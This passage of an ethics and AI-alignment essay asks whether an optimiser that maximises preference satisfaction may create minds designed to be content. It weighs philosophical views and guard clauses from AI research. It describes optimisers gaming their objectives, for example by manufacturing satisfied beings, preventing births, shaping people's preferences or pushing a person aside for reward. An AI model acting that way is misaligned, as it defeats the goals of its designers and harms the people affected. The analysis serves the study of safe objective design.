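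Parfit suggested that a theory of well-being should look at *global* preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole, and the woman may well prefer a life without the addiction. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to a person. This excludes mere dispositions to act. Warren Quinn gives the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off, for no further reason. An optimiser that counted such dispositions as wants could raise its score by creating beings that did nothing but switch on radios.

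Neither repair would delay a capable optimiser for long, because it could build beings that took true delight in surroundings requiring few resources and preferred their lives as a whole to any other. The philosopher Christoph Fehige's example is harder to deal with because it involves no addiction. Somebody paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Fehige asks whether this has really done her a favour. Many people would say no, even though Kate may be thrilled with the tree.

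Connie Rosati argues that what is good for someone has to suit the person she is, an explanation that Dietz counts in the reactive view's favour. The things a woman comes to care about through hypnosis, brain surgery or indoctrination do not suit her; instead, "she has been made to fit them."

This explanation works for Kate but not for a being that an optimiser builds from nothing. Kate had tastes of her own before she took the pill, and the new wish may be alien to them. A being that has loved red trees from its first moment has no earlier character that this love could go against, so its tastes suit it as well as anyone's tastes suit them.

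Dietz also mentions that choosing desires because the world already meets them looks like cheating, much as it would be cheating to make one's beliefs true by rearranging the facts. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire sets a standard for the world to meet. This objection applies whether the optimiser puts the convenient desire into Kate or into somebody new. However, it challenges only the optimiser's claim to have succeeded at its task, and a being could benefit even if that claim is unjustified.

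### The case for new desires

Everyday experience supports the proactive view. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby or dish she comes to love seems to benefit her, even if she felt no lack before. Someone who cares about hardly anything also seems to be missing something. Zinke adds the case of Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents would do well to encourage an interest in painting or sport instead.

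Ann's case does not support creating anyone. A new interest helps her because it replaces a desire that was bound to be frustrated, but a newcomer's contentment replaces nobody's frustration. The friend's hobby is a closer parallel, although we can compare her life with the hobby to her life without it, and a newcomer has no other life to compare.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, still thinks the inference from existing people to new ones is sound. If creating and satisfying a desire is good for an existing person, it should also be good to cause someone to exist who will develop and satisfy desires. He finds the new person's case simpler in one respect. New desires improve an existing person's life only if she remains psychologically continuous with who she was, since otherwise she has little reason to care about the person who will enjoy them. This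 condition doesn't apply to a new person, who has no past. On this reasoning, the ban on altering existing people leaves the AI with the less doubtful way of producing satisfied desires.

One can resist McMahan's inference by holding that moral reasons concern only individuals who exist, or will exist, whatever one decides. McMahan rejects this view because it would leave no reason, for the being's own sake, against creating someone whose every desire would be frustrated. Dietz's symmetry argument raises the same objection to the reactive view within a single life. Giving a person a new desire that will go unmet seems to harm her, so it is awkward to deny that giving her one that will be met can benefit her. The same argument applies to creating new people, and Frick and Pummer disagree about it in that form.

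Death provides a further argument for the proactive view. An infant who dies has lost a great deal, even though infants have no desires about the decades ahead. On the proactive view, the loss includes the satisfied desires the infant would have gone on to have, while on the reactive view it is hard to explain what the infant has lost. But the infant exists and so can lose something, whereas an Eve who is never created cannot. The argument therefore gives an optimiser no reason to create a being, though it gives a strong reason not to destroy one it has already made.

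### Satisfaction as a cancelled debt

Some philosophers explain the drug and the red tree by denying that a satisfied desire is ever a gain. Peter Singer reached this position while asking whether one life can make up for the loss of another. In *Taking Life* (2011), published online by the National Humanities Center, he distinguishes two ways of counting. On the "total" view, people should maximise utility even if the best way is to bring new sentient beings into existence. The "prior existence" view counts only beings whose existence is already a given.

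On the total view, it seems that anyone who kills a contented being can make up for the loss by creating another. Singer hoped to exempt persons from this, because they want to go on living and a newcomer's birth does not compensate them for dying. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why new preferences, created for the purpose, could not outweigh the old ones. In the ten-person example, the satisfaction of ninety newcomers could outweigh the original people's loss of all their satisfaction in this way.

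Singer's answer was the *debit view*, which McMahan recounts in detail. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. People with plenty of water do not make themselves thirsty in order to drink it. On this view, by satisfying the ninety newcomers' preferences, the optimiser would only cancel the debits created with them, and nothing would offset what the ten have lost.

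*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) presents a view called *antifrustrationism*. On this view, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal, and what matters is that people have as few frustrated preferences as possible.

If satisfying a new desire only makes up for having created it, a life in which every desire is met would be no better for the person than never having existed, and a single unmet desire would make it worse. Fehige accepts this, but Dietz expects that many people would not. McMahan adds that everyone begins life without desires, so every desire anyone has satisfied was once a new one. The view would therefore mean that nobody has ever gained anything by getting what they wanted.

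Singer saw that his view seemed to make it wrong to have children, since every child will have some unmet desires. He therefore added a kind of value that does not depend on preferences, found in things such as pleasure, love and knowledge. McMahan argues that this brings Hart's problem back. If the pleasure in a child's life can outweigh the child's frustrated desires, the pleasure in enough new lives can also outweigh one existing person's desire to live. Singer could avoid this only by ranking preferences above any amount of pleasure, but that would make having children wrong again.

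McMahan concedes that the debit view is right about some desires, using a distinction from Bernard Williams. A *conditional* desire, such as thirst, matters only if a person is going to stay alive. A *categorical* desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, gives her a reason to stay alive. Satisfying conditional desires only keeps her from being badly off, whereas satisfying categorical ones makes her life good.

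Conditional desires are likely to be the easiest for an optimiser to satisfy. Beings that wanted only warmth and water, and had both, would score 1.0 on the satisfaction measure, yet by McMahan's account they would have gained nothing positive. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness. If Russell was right, a being that never lacks anything may be less happy than its score suggests, and an optimiser aiming for happiness would have to give it something to strive for.

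### Wants that count once they exist

Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Even someone who thinks the hypnosis did her no good will probably agree that getting the book would now benefit her. Dietz calls this principle *Post-Acquisition Benefit*: once a person has a desire, satisfying it benefits her.

His other principle, *Bystander Benefit*, concerns timing. A bystander knows that the hypnotist is going to give the woman this desire, and cannot prevent it. Ordering the book today so that it arrives when she wants it seems to benefit her too, although she does not want it yet. Dietz finds both principles hard to deny, even for someone who holds the reactive view.

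For an optimiser, the principles mean that a measure may have to count what a being wants after it is created, even if the measure gives no credit for creating it. Narveson compared having children to making promises. People have a duty to keep their promises but no duty to make as many as possible, and in the same way they have duties to other people only once those people exist. By this analogy, an optimiser should get no credit for creating a being just to satisfy it, but should still respect what the being wants once it exists.

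Some ways of writing the reactive view into a measure would give bad results. A rule that excludes desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or a pill, would let an optimiser neglect the beings it builds, because it causes all their desires and the measure would therefore ignore them. Excluding all future desires would stop the optimiser from preparing a nursery for a child who is already on the way, contrary to Bystander Benefit.

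Dietz works out a version that avoids both problems. In each decision, a desire counts only if its existence does not depend on what the decider chooses. The hypnotist therefore gets no credit for satisfying a desire he is about to create, but the bystander does, and so does the hypnotist later, once the woman has the desire whatever he does next.

An optimiser could apply this rule one decision at a time. On Monday it decides whether to create a being that will want a warm room, and on Tuesday whether to heat the room. The being's satisfaction adds nothing to Monday's score, because the want depends on Monday's decision. On Tuesday the being exists whether or not the optimiser heats the room, so heating its room counts as much as heating anyone else's. The designer must also stop the optimiser from adding up the scores it expects on later days, or it will create the being on Monday to raise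 Tuesday's score.

Hibbard's system, which judges each decision by the values of the people alive at the time, would also give no credit on Monday for making the satisfied being. By Tuesday, the new being's values would count only if the existing members consented, whereas under Post-Acquisition Benefit its wants have a claim however those members vote.

Dietz thinks his rule has serious problems as a theory of well-being, since it allows the same life to be going well from one person's point of view and badly from another's. This need not trouble a designer, who is choosing what one system should act on. The philosopher Dale Dorsey makes a practical proposal with a similar advantage. He grants that a man would be better off if he took a pill that replaced his Olympic ambitions with an easily satisfied desire to be competent at shuffleboard, but denies that this gives the man a reason to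 take it. Dietz finds it hard to see how a person could lack a reason to make himself better off. A designer can leave that question open and adopt Dorsey's rule because it gives a system less reason to manufacture desires.

The optimiser's power creates a more practical difficulty. Dietz's bystander cannot affect what the woman will want, but a system that advises most families, or changes when and where people meet, affects which children they have. The existence of nearly everyone in the next generation may therefore depend on its decisions. Taken strictly, the rule would then exclude almost all of them until they were born. The designer could count children whom people would have had in some form anyway, though this again requires estimating what would have happened without the optimiser.

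### The ten people again

To apply the views to the ten people, we can start after the optimiser has raised their average satisfaction to 0.6 by improving their circumstances. It can then add thirty contented newcomers who do nothing for the ten, or create ten companions who raise each of the ten to 0.95. Every new being has a satisfaction of 1.0, and a person's frustration is 1 minus their satisfaction.

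| What the optimiser measures | Thirty newcomers | Ten companions |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, counting everyone | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.975 |
| Total satisfaction, counting everyone | 6 to 36 | 6 to 19.5 |
| Total frustration, counting everyone | 4 to 4 | 4 to 0.5 |
| Average satisfaction of those who exist whatever it decides | 0.6 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.95 |

The top two rows are proactive measures and reward both plans. The third row is antifrustrationist and the last is reactive, and neither rewards adding the thirty newcomers. An antifrustrationist measure has to use total frustration, because adding thirty beings with no frustrations would lower the average from 0.4 to 0.1. But nearly everyone who is born will have some unmet desires, so an optimiser that minimised total frustration would have a reason to prevent births, which it could do without altering anyone's mind.

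The reactive measure avoids that danger but doesn't count the companions' welfare before they exist. The optimiser would choose miserable companions who raised the ten to 0.95 over contented ones who raised them to 0.94. The companions' wants would count once they existed, but by then the optimiser might be unable to do much for them, especially if it had built them to want something impossible.

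Narveson's own position suggests a correction. He thought people have a duty not to have a child they know would be miserable, but no duty to have a happy one. Having a miserable child creates someone whose suffering the parents could have prevented, whereas having no child does not. A designer could follow him by counting a new being's life against a plan if it would be miserable and otherwise leaving it out. This is less strict than antifrustrationism, which counts every unmet desire, but somebody has to decide how bad a life must be to count as miserable. The contented companions would not count as miserable under any such threshold, and the optimiser would still gain by making them because they satisfy the desires of the ten people who already exist.

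## Whether a being designed to be content is wronged

Suppose an optimiser makes a woman who loves the man it made her for, enjoys the life it provides and would change nothing about either. Many people will feel that the optimiser has wronged her, but it is hard to say how. She seems to have nothing to complain about. The optimiser overrode none of her earlier wishes, because she had none. Nor did it deprive her of a freer life, because she would never have existed if it had chosen differently.

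### Why she seems to have no complaint

Behind this difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Applied to the companion, it takes the form of a short argument:

- An act wrongs someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- If the optimiser had not made the companion as it did, she would never have existed.
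- Her life is worth living, so existing is no worse for her than never existing.
- Therefore, making her does not wrong her.

In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen uses the story of Rumpelstiltskin to show how odd the results can be when a choice determines who will exist. The miller's daughter promises Rumpelstiltskin her firstborn child. If she had refused, she would never have married the king, and any first child she had would have been somebody else. As long as the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, her promise apparently hurts nobody.

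Anyone who wants to resist this conclusion must show either that an act can wrong a person without leaving her worse off, or that this act is wrong for a reason that does not depend on its having a victim.

### Petersen and the Person-o-Matic

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building artificial people who are designed to want to do jobs that humans dislike. He assumes they would be persons with full moral standing, whom nobody could own. He does not consider this slavery, because a slave works against her will. If a robot built to love laundry reasoned its way out of that love, forcing it to continue would be slavery. If the laundry ran out, people would owe the robot some help in pursuing its aims.

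Petersen's defence covers only minds designed "from scratch". He thinks it is uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have opposed. The editing ban makes the same distinction between creating minds and altering existing ones, so if Petersen is right, a designer who adopts the ban but still allows new minds to be created may have made no moral mistake.

In the later paper, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which builds a person to almost any specification, out of metal or living tissue, at the press of a button. One button combines the DNA of two willing partners to produce an ordinary infant, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. Other buttons produce a child who is never tempted by tobacco or who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics, and an adult who most enjoys making others happy. The most controversial buttons produce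 people who delight in clean laundry or well-run sewers. At each stage, Petersen asks what has changed that could make pressing the button wrong.

Much of Petersen's argument rests on the premise that a mind's origin makes no difference to its freedom. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce people who loved helping others above all else, and giving birth to such a person would not be wrong. The Person-o-Matic could build an exact molecular duplicate of that person today. Petersen finds it hard to see how only the evolved person could be free, or how it could be wrong to create only the duplicate.

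The duplicate may well be just as free, but her maker could still have wronged her. Two people can have identical bruises, one from a fall and one from a punch, and only the person who was punched has a complaint against anyone. If wrongs depend on what people do to each other, we can't tell from the duplicate's molecules alone whether her maker wronged her.

Petersen also considers the objection that a life of laundry is unfulfilling. He replies that a person built to love laundry might prefer it to Shakespeare after trying both. Even if her life is worse than a sculptor's, she could not have been the sculptor, because pressing the sculptor button would have produced someone else. He accepts that making the launderer instead of the sculptor may be wrong, since the world would then contain less well-being, even though no particular person would have lost any. But if both can be made, making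 the launderer as well as the sculptor only adds a worthwhile life. In the 2007 paper, Petersen argues that anyone who objects to this must also think the world gets a little worse whenever a dolphin is born.

The concession about substitution is a bigger problem for an optimiser than for somebody buying a laundry robot. If the same resources could support ten ambitious beings or thirty placid ones, an optimiser makes the thirty instead of the ten. Nearly every placid being therefore replaces somebody who would have had a richer life. Whether the thirty have less total well-being depends on how much a placid life is worth, but Petersen's defence of merely adding lives does not cover replacing them.

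He is also less confident than his arguments suggest. He rules out designing people to be miserable, to want to kill or to crave dangerous work. He admits that the permitted buttons sometimes seem "ethically fishy" to him. He warns that people who stood to gain from robot servants would have a strong incentive to find the practice acceptable, and recommends a wide margin for error.

### A fault in the designer

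In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2023) lists several objections to designing willing servants, including one he made in 2019. In that objection, he concedes that the servants might be autonomous and that making them might do more good than harm, but he argues that the programmers' attitude is wrong because it displays manipulativeness, a vice in the tradition of Aristotle's ethics. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others do what he wants. On this view, someone who builds a person with an overwhelming desire to serve is manipulative because he has chosen her career before she can consider another.

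This argument assumes that a bad attitude can make an act wrong even if the act harms nobody. If so, the non-identity problem does not undermine the argument, which does not need a victim who is worse off. But for the same reason, it does not show that the companion herself has a complaint. It is also unclear whose attitude is at fault when the designer is an optimiser. The AI in Yudkowsky's story determined what the verthandi would want, but it may lack the kind of character that can have vices. The man who built it never meant to create anyone, so he seems guilty of carelessness.

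Parents also steer their children, so a critic could ask why design is worse. One answer is that parents can give reasons and a child can argue back, whereas nobody can reason with a person who does not yet exist. But by that reasoning, deliberately choosing any first desire would be manipulative, even a dislike of cruelty. A designer could avoid the charge by leaving a being's desires to chance, but an optimiser has little reason to create a being whose desires it did not choose.

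Chomanski rejects the idea that designing a mind is like controlling one. He imagines a professor who wants a gifted student to become his intellectual heir. In one version he gives her one-sided career advice, and in another he slips a mind-control pill into her water. Either way she ends up with an overwhelming desire to be a philosopher, but the pill is worse because it overrides values and abilities she had developed independently of him. Programmers cannot override the values of a person they are creating, because she doesn't have any yet.

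Chomanski thinks a closer comparison is a professor who, for his own purposes, gradually instils a love of philosophy in a first-year student with no career plans. The professor behaves badly, but imprisoning him would be excessive. Chomanski concludes that criminal law should generally permit the creation of willing servants, with a possible exception for extremely servile ones, even though creating them may well be immoral.

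His reason for tolerance does not apply to a guard clause. He objects to the state punishing people for a wrong of this kind, but a rule that stops an AI from making companions punishes nobody. A designer could accept his view of the law and still forbid the AI to make them.

### Bales on autonomy

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing AI servants wrongs the servants themselves. He considers a case that is hard for his view, in which the servants are about as intelligent as humans, take joy in their work, never have to do anything immoral, may leave whenever they like, and have no desires unrelated to their service. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

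Part of Bales's case is that the servants' aims all derive from somebody else's. A servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the deferential wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, she presumably has some wishes of her own. Bales thinks that someone who lives like this fails to respond to their own worth, and that anyone who designs them to live this way fails to respect them.

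The rest of his case concerns where the desires came from. He holds that a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator, whatever those desires are. Here he disagrees with Petersen's argument about duplicates. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and her relations with others, and he supports this with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is not hard-working until the dean hypnotises her and makes her Ann's psychological twin. Despite this likeness, Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not.

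Bales also answers the non-identity problem by denying that an act must leave somebody worse off to be wrong. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may act wrongly even if she ends up no worse off. In a more serious example from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all. To explain why, Bales uses Doran Smolkin's proposal that, roughly, creating someone wrongs her if her life will lack one of the central goods that people need to flourish. Autonomy is one of those goods.

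The obvious reply is that Beth is a poor comparison for the servants, because the dean replaced her way of life and they had no earlier one to replace. The slave child is also an imperfect comparison, since slavery will presumably frustrate many of the child's desires, while the servants' lives frustrate none of theirs. Bales would say that the servants still lack autonomy, but the dispute is over whether that is true of someone with no earlier desires.

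His argument also applies better to some created beings than to others. A companion who wants only what her partner wants is the kind of servant he describes. The verthandi have different personalities, so they presumably have some wants of their own. Beings created only to be counted in the satisfaction measure may serve nobody. For example, someone built to love walking would walk because she enjoys it, not because anybody else wants her to.

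The argument about origins could still apply to her, since the optimiser chose her love of walking because it was easy to satisfy. Bales suspects that a creator can preserve a being's autonomy by choosing its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaving it substantial freedom in how it pursues them. An optimiser has reason to make its beings satisfied but also to deny them this freedom, because a being who can reconsider what she wants may one day want something harder to provide. The safest design is therefore a being who can never lose her present tastes. On Mele's account, as Bales reads it, giving a being desires that she is practically unable to shed amounts to compulsion, even if the desires are not servile.

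### Diana's zygote and Sally's new values

Mele devised another case that removes the earlier self altogether. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, which are deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws allow only one future. She therefore assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, that she knows will grow into a man named Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, with excellent self-control. When the time comes, he thinks carefully, decides that the act is best and does it. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, sets out the argument that Mele built on this case:

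- Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
- There is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any other person in a deterministic universe.
- Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided whether Ernie is free. The argument is about free will, but the claim about Ernie also bears on created companions. If Diana's design takes away Ernie's freedom before he has a mind, then designing a mind can do the same kind of damage as altering one.

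For comparison, Mele describes Sweet Sally, one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, considers the idea, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and does it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes two main ways of explaining why Sally seems not to be responsible.

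On *bypassing* views, Sally is not responsible because the psychologists changed her values without engaging her capacity to assess them. This explanation does not extend to Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. On *manipulator-focused* views, people are not responsible when they are subject to another agent's will. These views can explain both Sally's case and Ernie's but have trouble with Natalie's, in which an electromagnetic storm causes the same change that Sally undergoes. Many people think Natalie is not responsible either, although nobody manipulated her.

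Fischer argues that Diana's plans make no difference to Ernie's responsibility. Suppose Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him by accident when their contraception fails. Nobody would think this affects whether he is responsible for what he does at 30. Fischer then supposes that they wanted a baby, that they had detailed wishes about the child, and finally that they conceived him at a particular moment so that he would perform a particular act 30 years later. He finds no stage at which their intentions begin to affect Ernie's responsibility, and he thinks replacing the parents with Diana makes no difference either. He concedes that someone who starts from Diana and reasons in the other direction may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls this a stalemate. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) accepts that responsibility depends on a person's history, but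 argues that compatibilists, who think people can be responsible in a deterministic universe, can still answer Mele's challenge.

Psychological experiments suggest why the earlier self matters so much to people. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova describes a study by Chandra Sripada in which a scientist takes a baby named Bill from an orphanage and raises him to hate and kill a particular woman. Participants held Bill less responsible than they did in a control story, largely because they doubted that the killing reflected who he was deep down. When Sripada added a paragraph saying that Bill knew the truth about the woman and had hopes and values like anyone else, most participants said he had killed her of his own free will. Cova suggests that people may see victims of manipulation as torn between their original values and the added ones. Ernie, the designed person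 in the zygote argument, has no original values to conflict with added ones, and Cova concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument.

Someone who is responsible for what they do may still have a complaint against their maker. If Diana designed Ernie to wreck his own life at 30, he might be fully responsible for the wreck and still resent her for planning it. Sally certainly has a complaint against the psychologists, whether or not she is responsible for the killing. She was a gentle woman, and they destroyed her values and gave her ones that would have horrified her, whereas Diana destroyed nothing of Ernie's.

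The editing ban therefore reflects a real moral difference, because altering an existing person can override what she already cares about, and creating someone cannot. But the ban rules out only one kind of wrong, so an act it permits may still be wrong. Kavka's couple, for example, acted wrongly without overriding any of their child's values. A designer who wanted to protect created beings would need further rules about what their lives must contain, such as some freedom to change their minds. Ernie has that freedom, since Mele stipulates that he can shed any desire that drives his action. A being whose contentment is permanent lacks it, so she may have been wronged even if Ernie was not.

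It can also be hard to tell creating a mind from altering one. Bales mentions that training an AI might amount to brainwashing if it changes desires the AI already has. A developer may see all of training as creating a mind, but someone with her own desires might already exist halfway through. Celestia, the AI in "Friendship is Optimal", removed parts of Butterscotch's history when giving her a separate mind. Whether this was design or editing depends on whether Butterscotch was already someone, so a designer who relies on the ban on altering existing people has to say when a mind begins.

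### What a designed being's agreement proves

The companion would probably defend her own design, but that wouldn't settle whether she was wronged. Sally also approves of her new values after thinking about them. On one well-known view, Sally's approval is enough to make her choices her own. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote Harry Frankfurt's claim that how freely a person acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead her to choose as she does. But even if Frankfurt is right about Sally's freedom, her approval does not excuse the psychologists for changing her values overnight.

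A created being has no earlier self who might object to what she is now, so her approval deserves more weight than Sally's. Her approval is good evidence that she likes her life, but poor evidence that her designer chose well, because a capable designer could have produced the same approval of almost any life.

A being's approval of its own design may be only weak evidence that the design is good. Suppose that good and bad designs are equally likely, and that 99% of well-designed beings approve of their design, as do 95% of badly designed ones. If a being approves, the chance that its design is good rises from 50% to only 51%. If it disapproves, the chance that its design is bad rises to 83%, because disapproval is five times as common among the badly designed. But if the designer can guarantee that every being approves, approval is no evidence of a good design, and there will be no disapproval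 to indicate a bad one.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. It also wants to know where Claude disagrees. An optimiser that scores itself by satisfaction has the opposite incentive, because every complaint lowers its score and the surest way to prevent complaints is to create beings who never complain.

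Even Petersen does not think a being's agreement is always enough. One of Douglas Adams's comic novels includes an animal that breeders designed to want to be eaten and that is intelligent enough to tell diners so. Petersen thinks this case is probably impermissible.

### If nobody is there to wrong

All these arguments assume that the created being has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. People disagree about whether any AI system does. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argued in 2026 that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. On his view, designers cannot wrong today's AI companions, however devoted the companions seem. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, which leaves open whether a designer could wrong one.

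If a companion has no inner life, the remaining objections concern other people. Yudkowsky worries that humans would withdraw from each other. Another worry is that people used to obedient machines will expect the same obedience from humans. Petersen replies that people can usually tell who enjoys what. For example, few assume that everyone likes haggis because some people do.

Uncertainty makes a ban on creating new minds harder to apply. A designer who shared Suleyman's view of today's systems could let an optimiser produce any number of companions like them. Someone who shared Anthropic's uncertainty would need a way to tell which companions might have experiences, and as Bales notes, nobody has a robust understanding of what gives a being moral status. He recommends ensuring that an AI either lacks moral status or is not a willing servant. When moral status is uncertain, giving the companion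 some independence is safer, even though it may make her less satisfying to her partner.

If an optimiser's target is how happy people are, creating a being that feels nothing adds nothing to the total. Any new being that does add to it has experiences, and so is presumably someone the optimiser can wrong. If the target instead counts satisfied wants whether or not anyone feels them, the optimiser could fill the world with systems that want something, get it and experience nothing, and there might be nobody among them to wrong or benefit.

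## Constraints on persons compared with constraints on outcomes

A designer who wants to stop an optimiser from creating new satisfied minds can protect people more thoroughly or restrict the kind of world the optimiser may bring about. The table compares six guard clauses, three of each kind. The last column matters as much as the others because a clause that also forbids teaching or medicine would deprive people of much of what they wanted an AI for.

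| Guard clause | Companions | Counted members | Successors | Harmless conduct it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct tampering with existing minds | Open | Open | Open | Brain treatments that patients ask for |
| No influence on what existing people want | Mostly blocked | Open | Open | Teaching, therapy and advice |
| No tampering with anyone who will ever exist | Open, unless design counts as tampering | Open, unless design counts as tampering | Open, unless design counts as tampering | Fertility treatment, if design counts |
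| No new minds | Blocked, except for mindless ones | Blocked | Partly blocked | Fertility treatment, and perhaps detailed predictions of people |
| A cap on numbers | Open up to the cap | Limited | Open | Helping people have children once the population reaches the cap |
| Only the population that would have existed without the AI | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked in principle | Saving lives |

### Shielding existing people from all influence

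An optimiser that is banned from tampering with people directly can still change them through their surroundings and company, so the obvious fix is to forbid any influence on what they want. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the Alice and Bob examples, define influence exactly. At each step, their model contains a state of the world and a person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action helps determine both states at the next step.

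An AI influences someone if that person's cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Chance affects both cases, so the definition compares probabilities:

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>, … given what the AI does) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>, … given that it does nothing)

A total ban on influence requires the two sides to be equal. That rules out nearly every companion, since almost anyone who shares a person's life changes what that person wants, but it allows contented newcomers who live on another continent and never meet the ten original people. The ban could also leave the ten worse off, because better food, housing and company might change their wants and so be forbidden. If the optimiser therefore leaves them as they are, it needs forty newcomers instead of thirty to reach its target.

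The ban also forbids influence that people seek out. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be valuable mainly because they change their users. When the researchers added a ban on influence to the goal of satisfying people from moment to moment, doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples.

The ban would be difficult to enforce because people's answers vary even when no one is trying to change them. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over several sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. If someone's answers change after meeting a companion, she may therefore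 not have influenced them.

Keeping people's preferences fixed is also a form of influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what the assistants have learned. At each step, a person's values move towards those that suit current conditions at a rate *w*, and towards the assistant's record of them at a rate α. The record catches up with the person at a rate λ. If the best-suited values move by *v* at each step, and other people and random changes play no part, these rules imply that the person eventually trails them by:

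v × (1 + α/λ) / w

When *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, a person with no assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05 makes the gap five times as large by slowing the change in the person's existing values, without giving them new ones. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in and recommend alignment that adapts over time.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

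If a designer allows an optimiser some influence over people, the designer must specify which version of a person it should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
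| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often allows only inaction |
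| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Misses long-term harm and still permits quick manipulation |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the designer selecting well |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI can still have a reason to change a person when it uses the person's initial ratings. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that treats his original ambition as final will encourage him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and will keep him at it even though he rates every step at −10.

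ParetoUD requires that every version of the person rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Doing nothing always passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that if nothing else passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

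Carroll and colleagues also suggest that their model could represent the changing preferences of a whole society. Creating people would then count as influence, because it changes what the society prefers. A unanimity rule would block the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", since humanity the day before would have objected. But an optimiser that can create almost any mind can also produce a society that objects to almost anything, so if every possible society has a veto, the optimiser may be unable to do anything.

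### Removing the reward for creating people

A designer can stop giving the optimiser credit for influence instead of forbidding it, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their simulated recommender. Their method applies to any part of the world that is *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Who exists is delicate in both respects.

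Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points. Their method instead scores each plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever the AI does. Pushing then appears to gain nothing, so the AI takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

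A designer could treat the arrival of new people in the same way, scoring every plan as if the only newcomers were those who would have been born anyway. With the ten people at 0.6, adding thirty contented newcomers would leave the score at 0.6. Creating ten companions would also leave it at 0.6, because the score would ignore the pleasure the original ten take in their company. This method is better than counting only the original ten, which still rewards the optimiser for making companions. This method also removes the reward for engineering successors.

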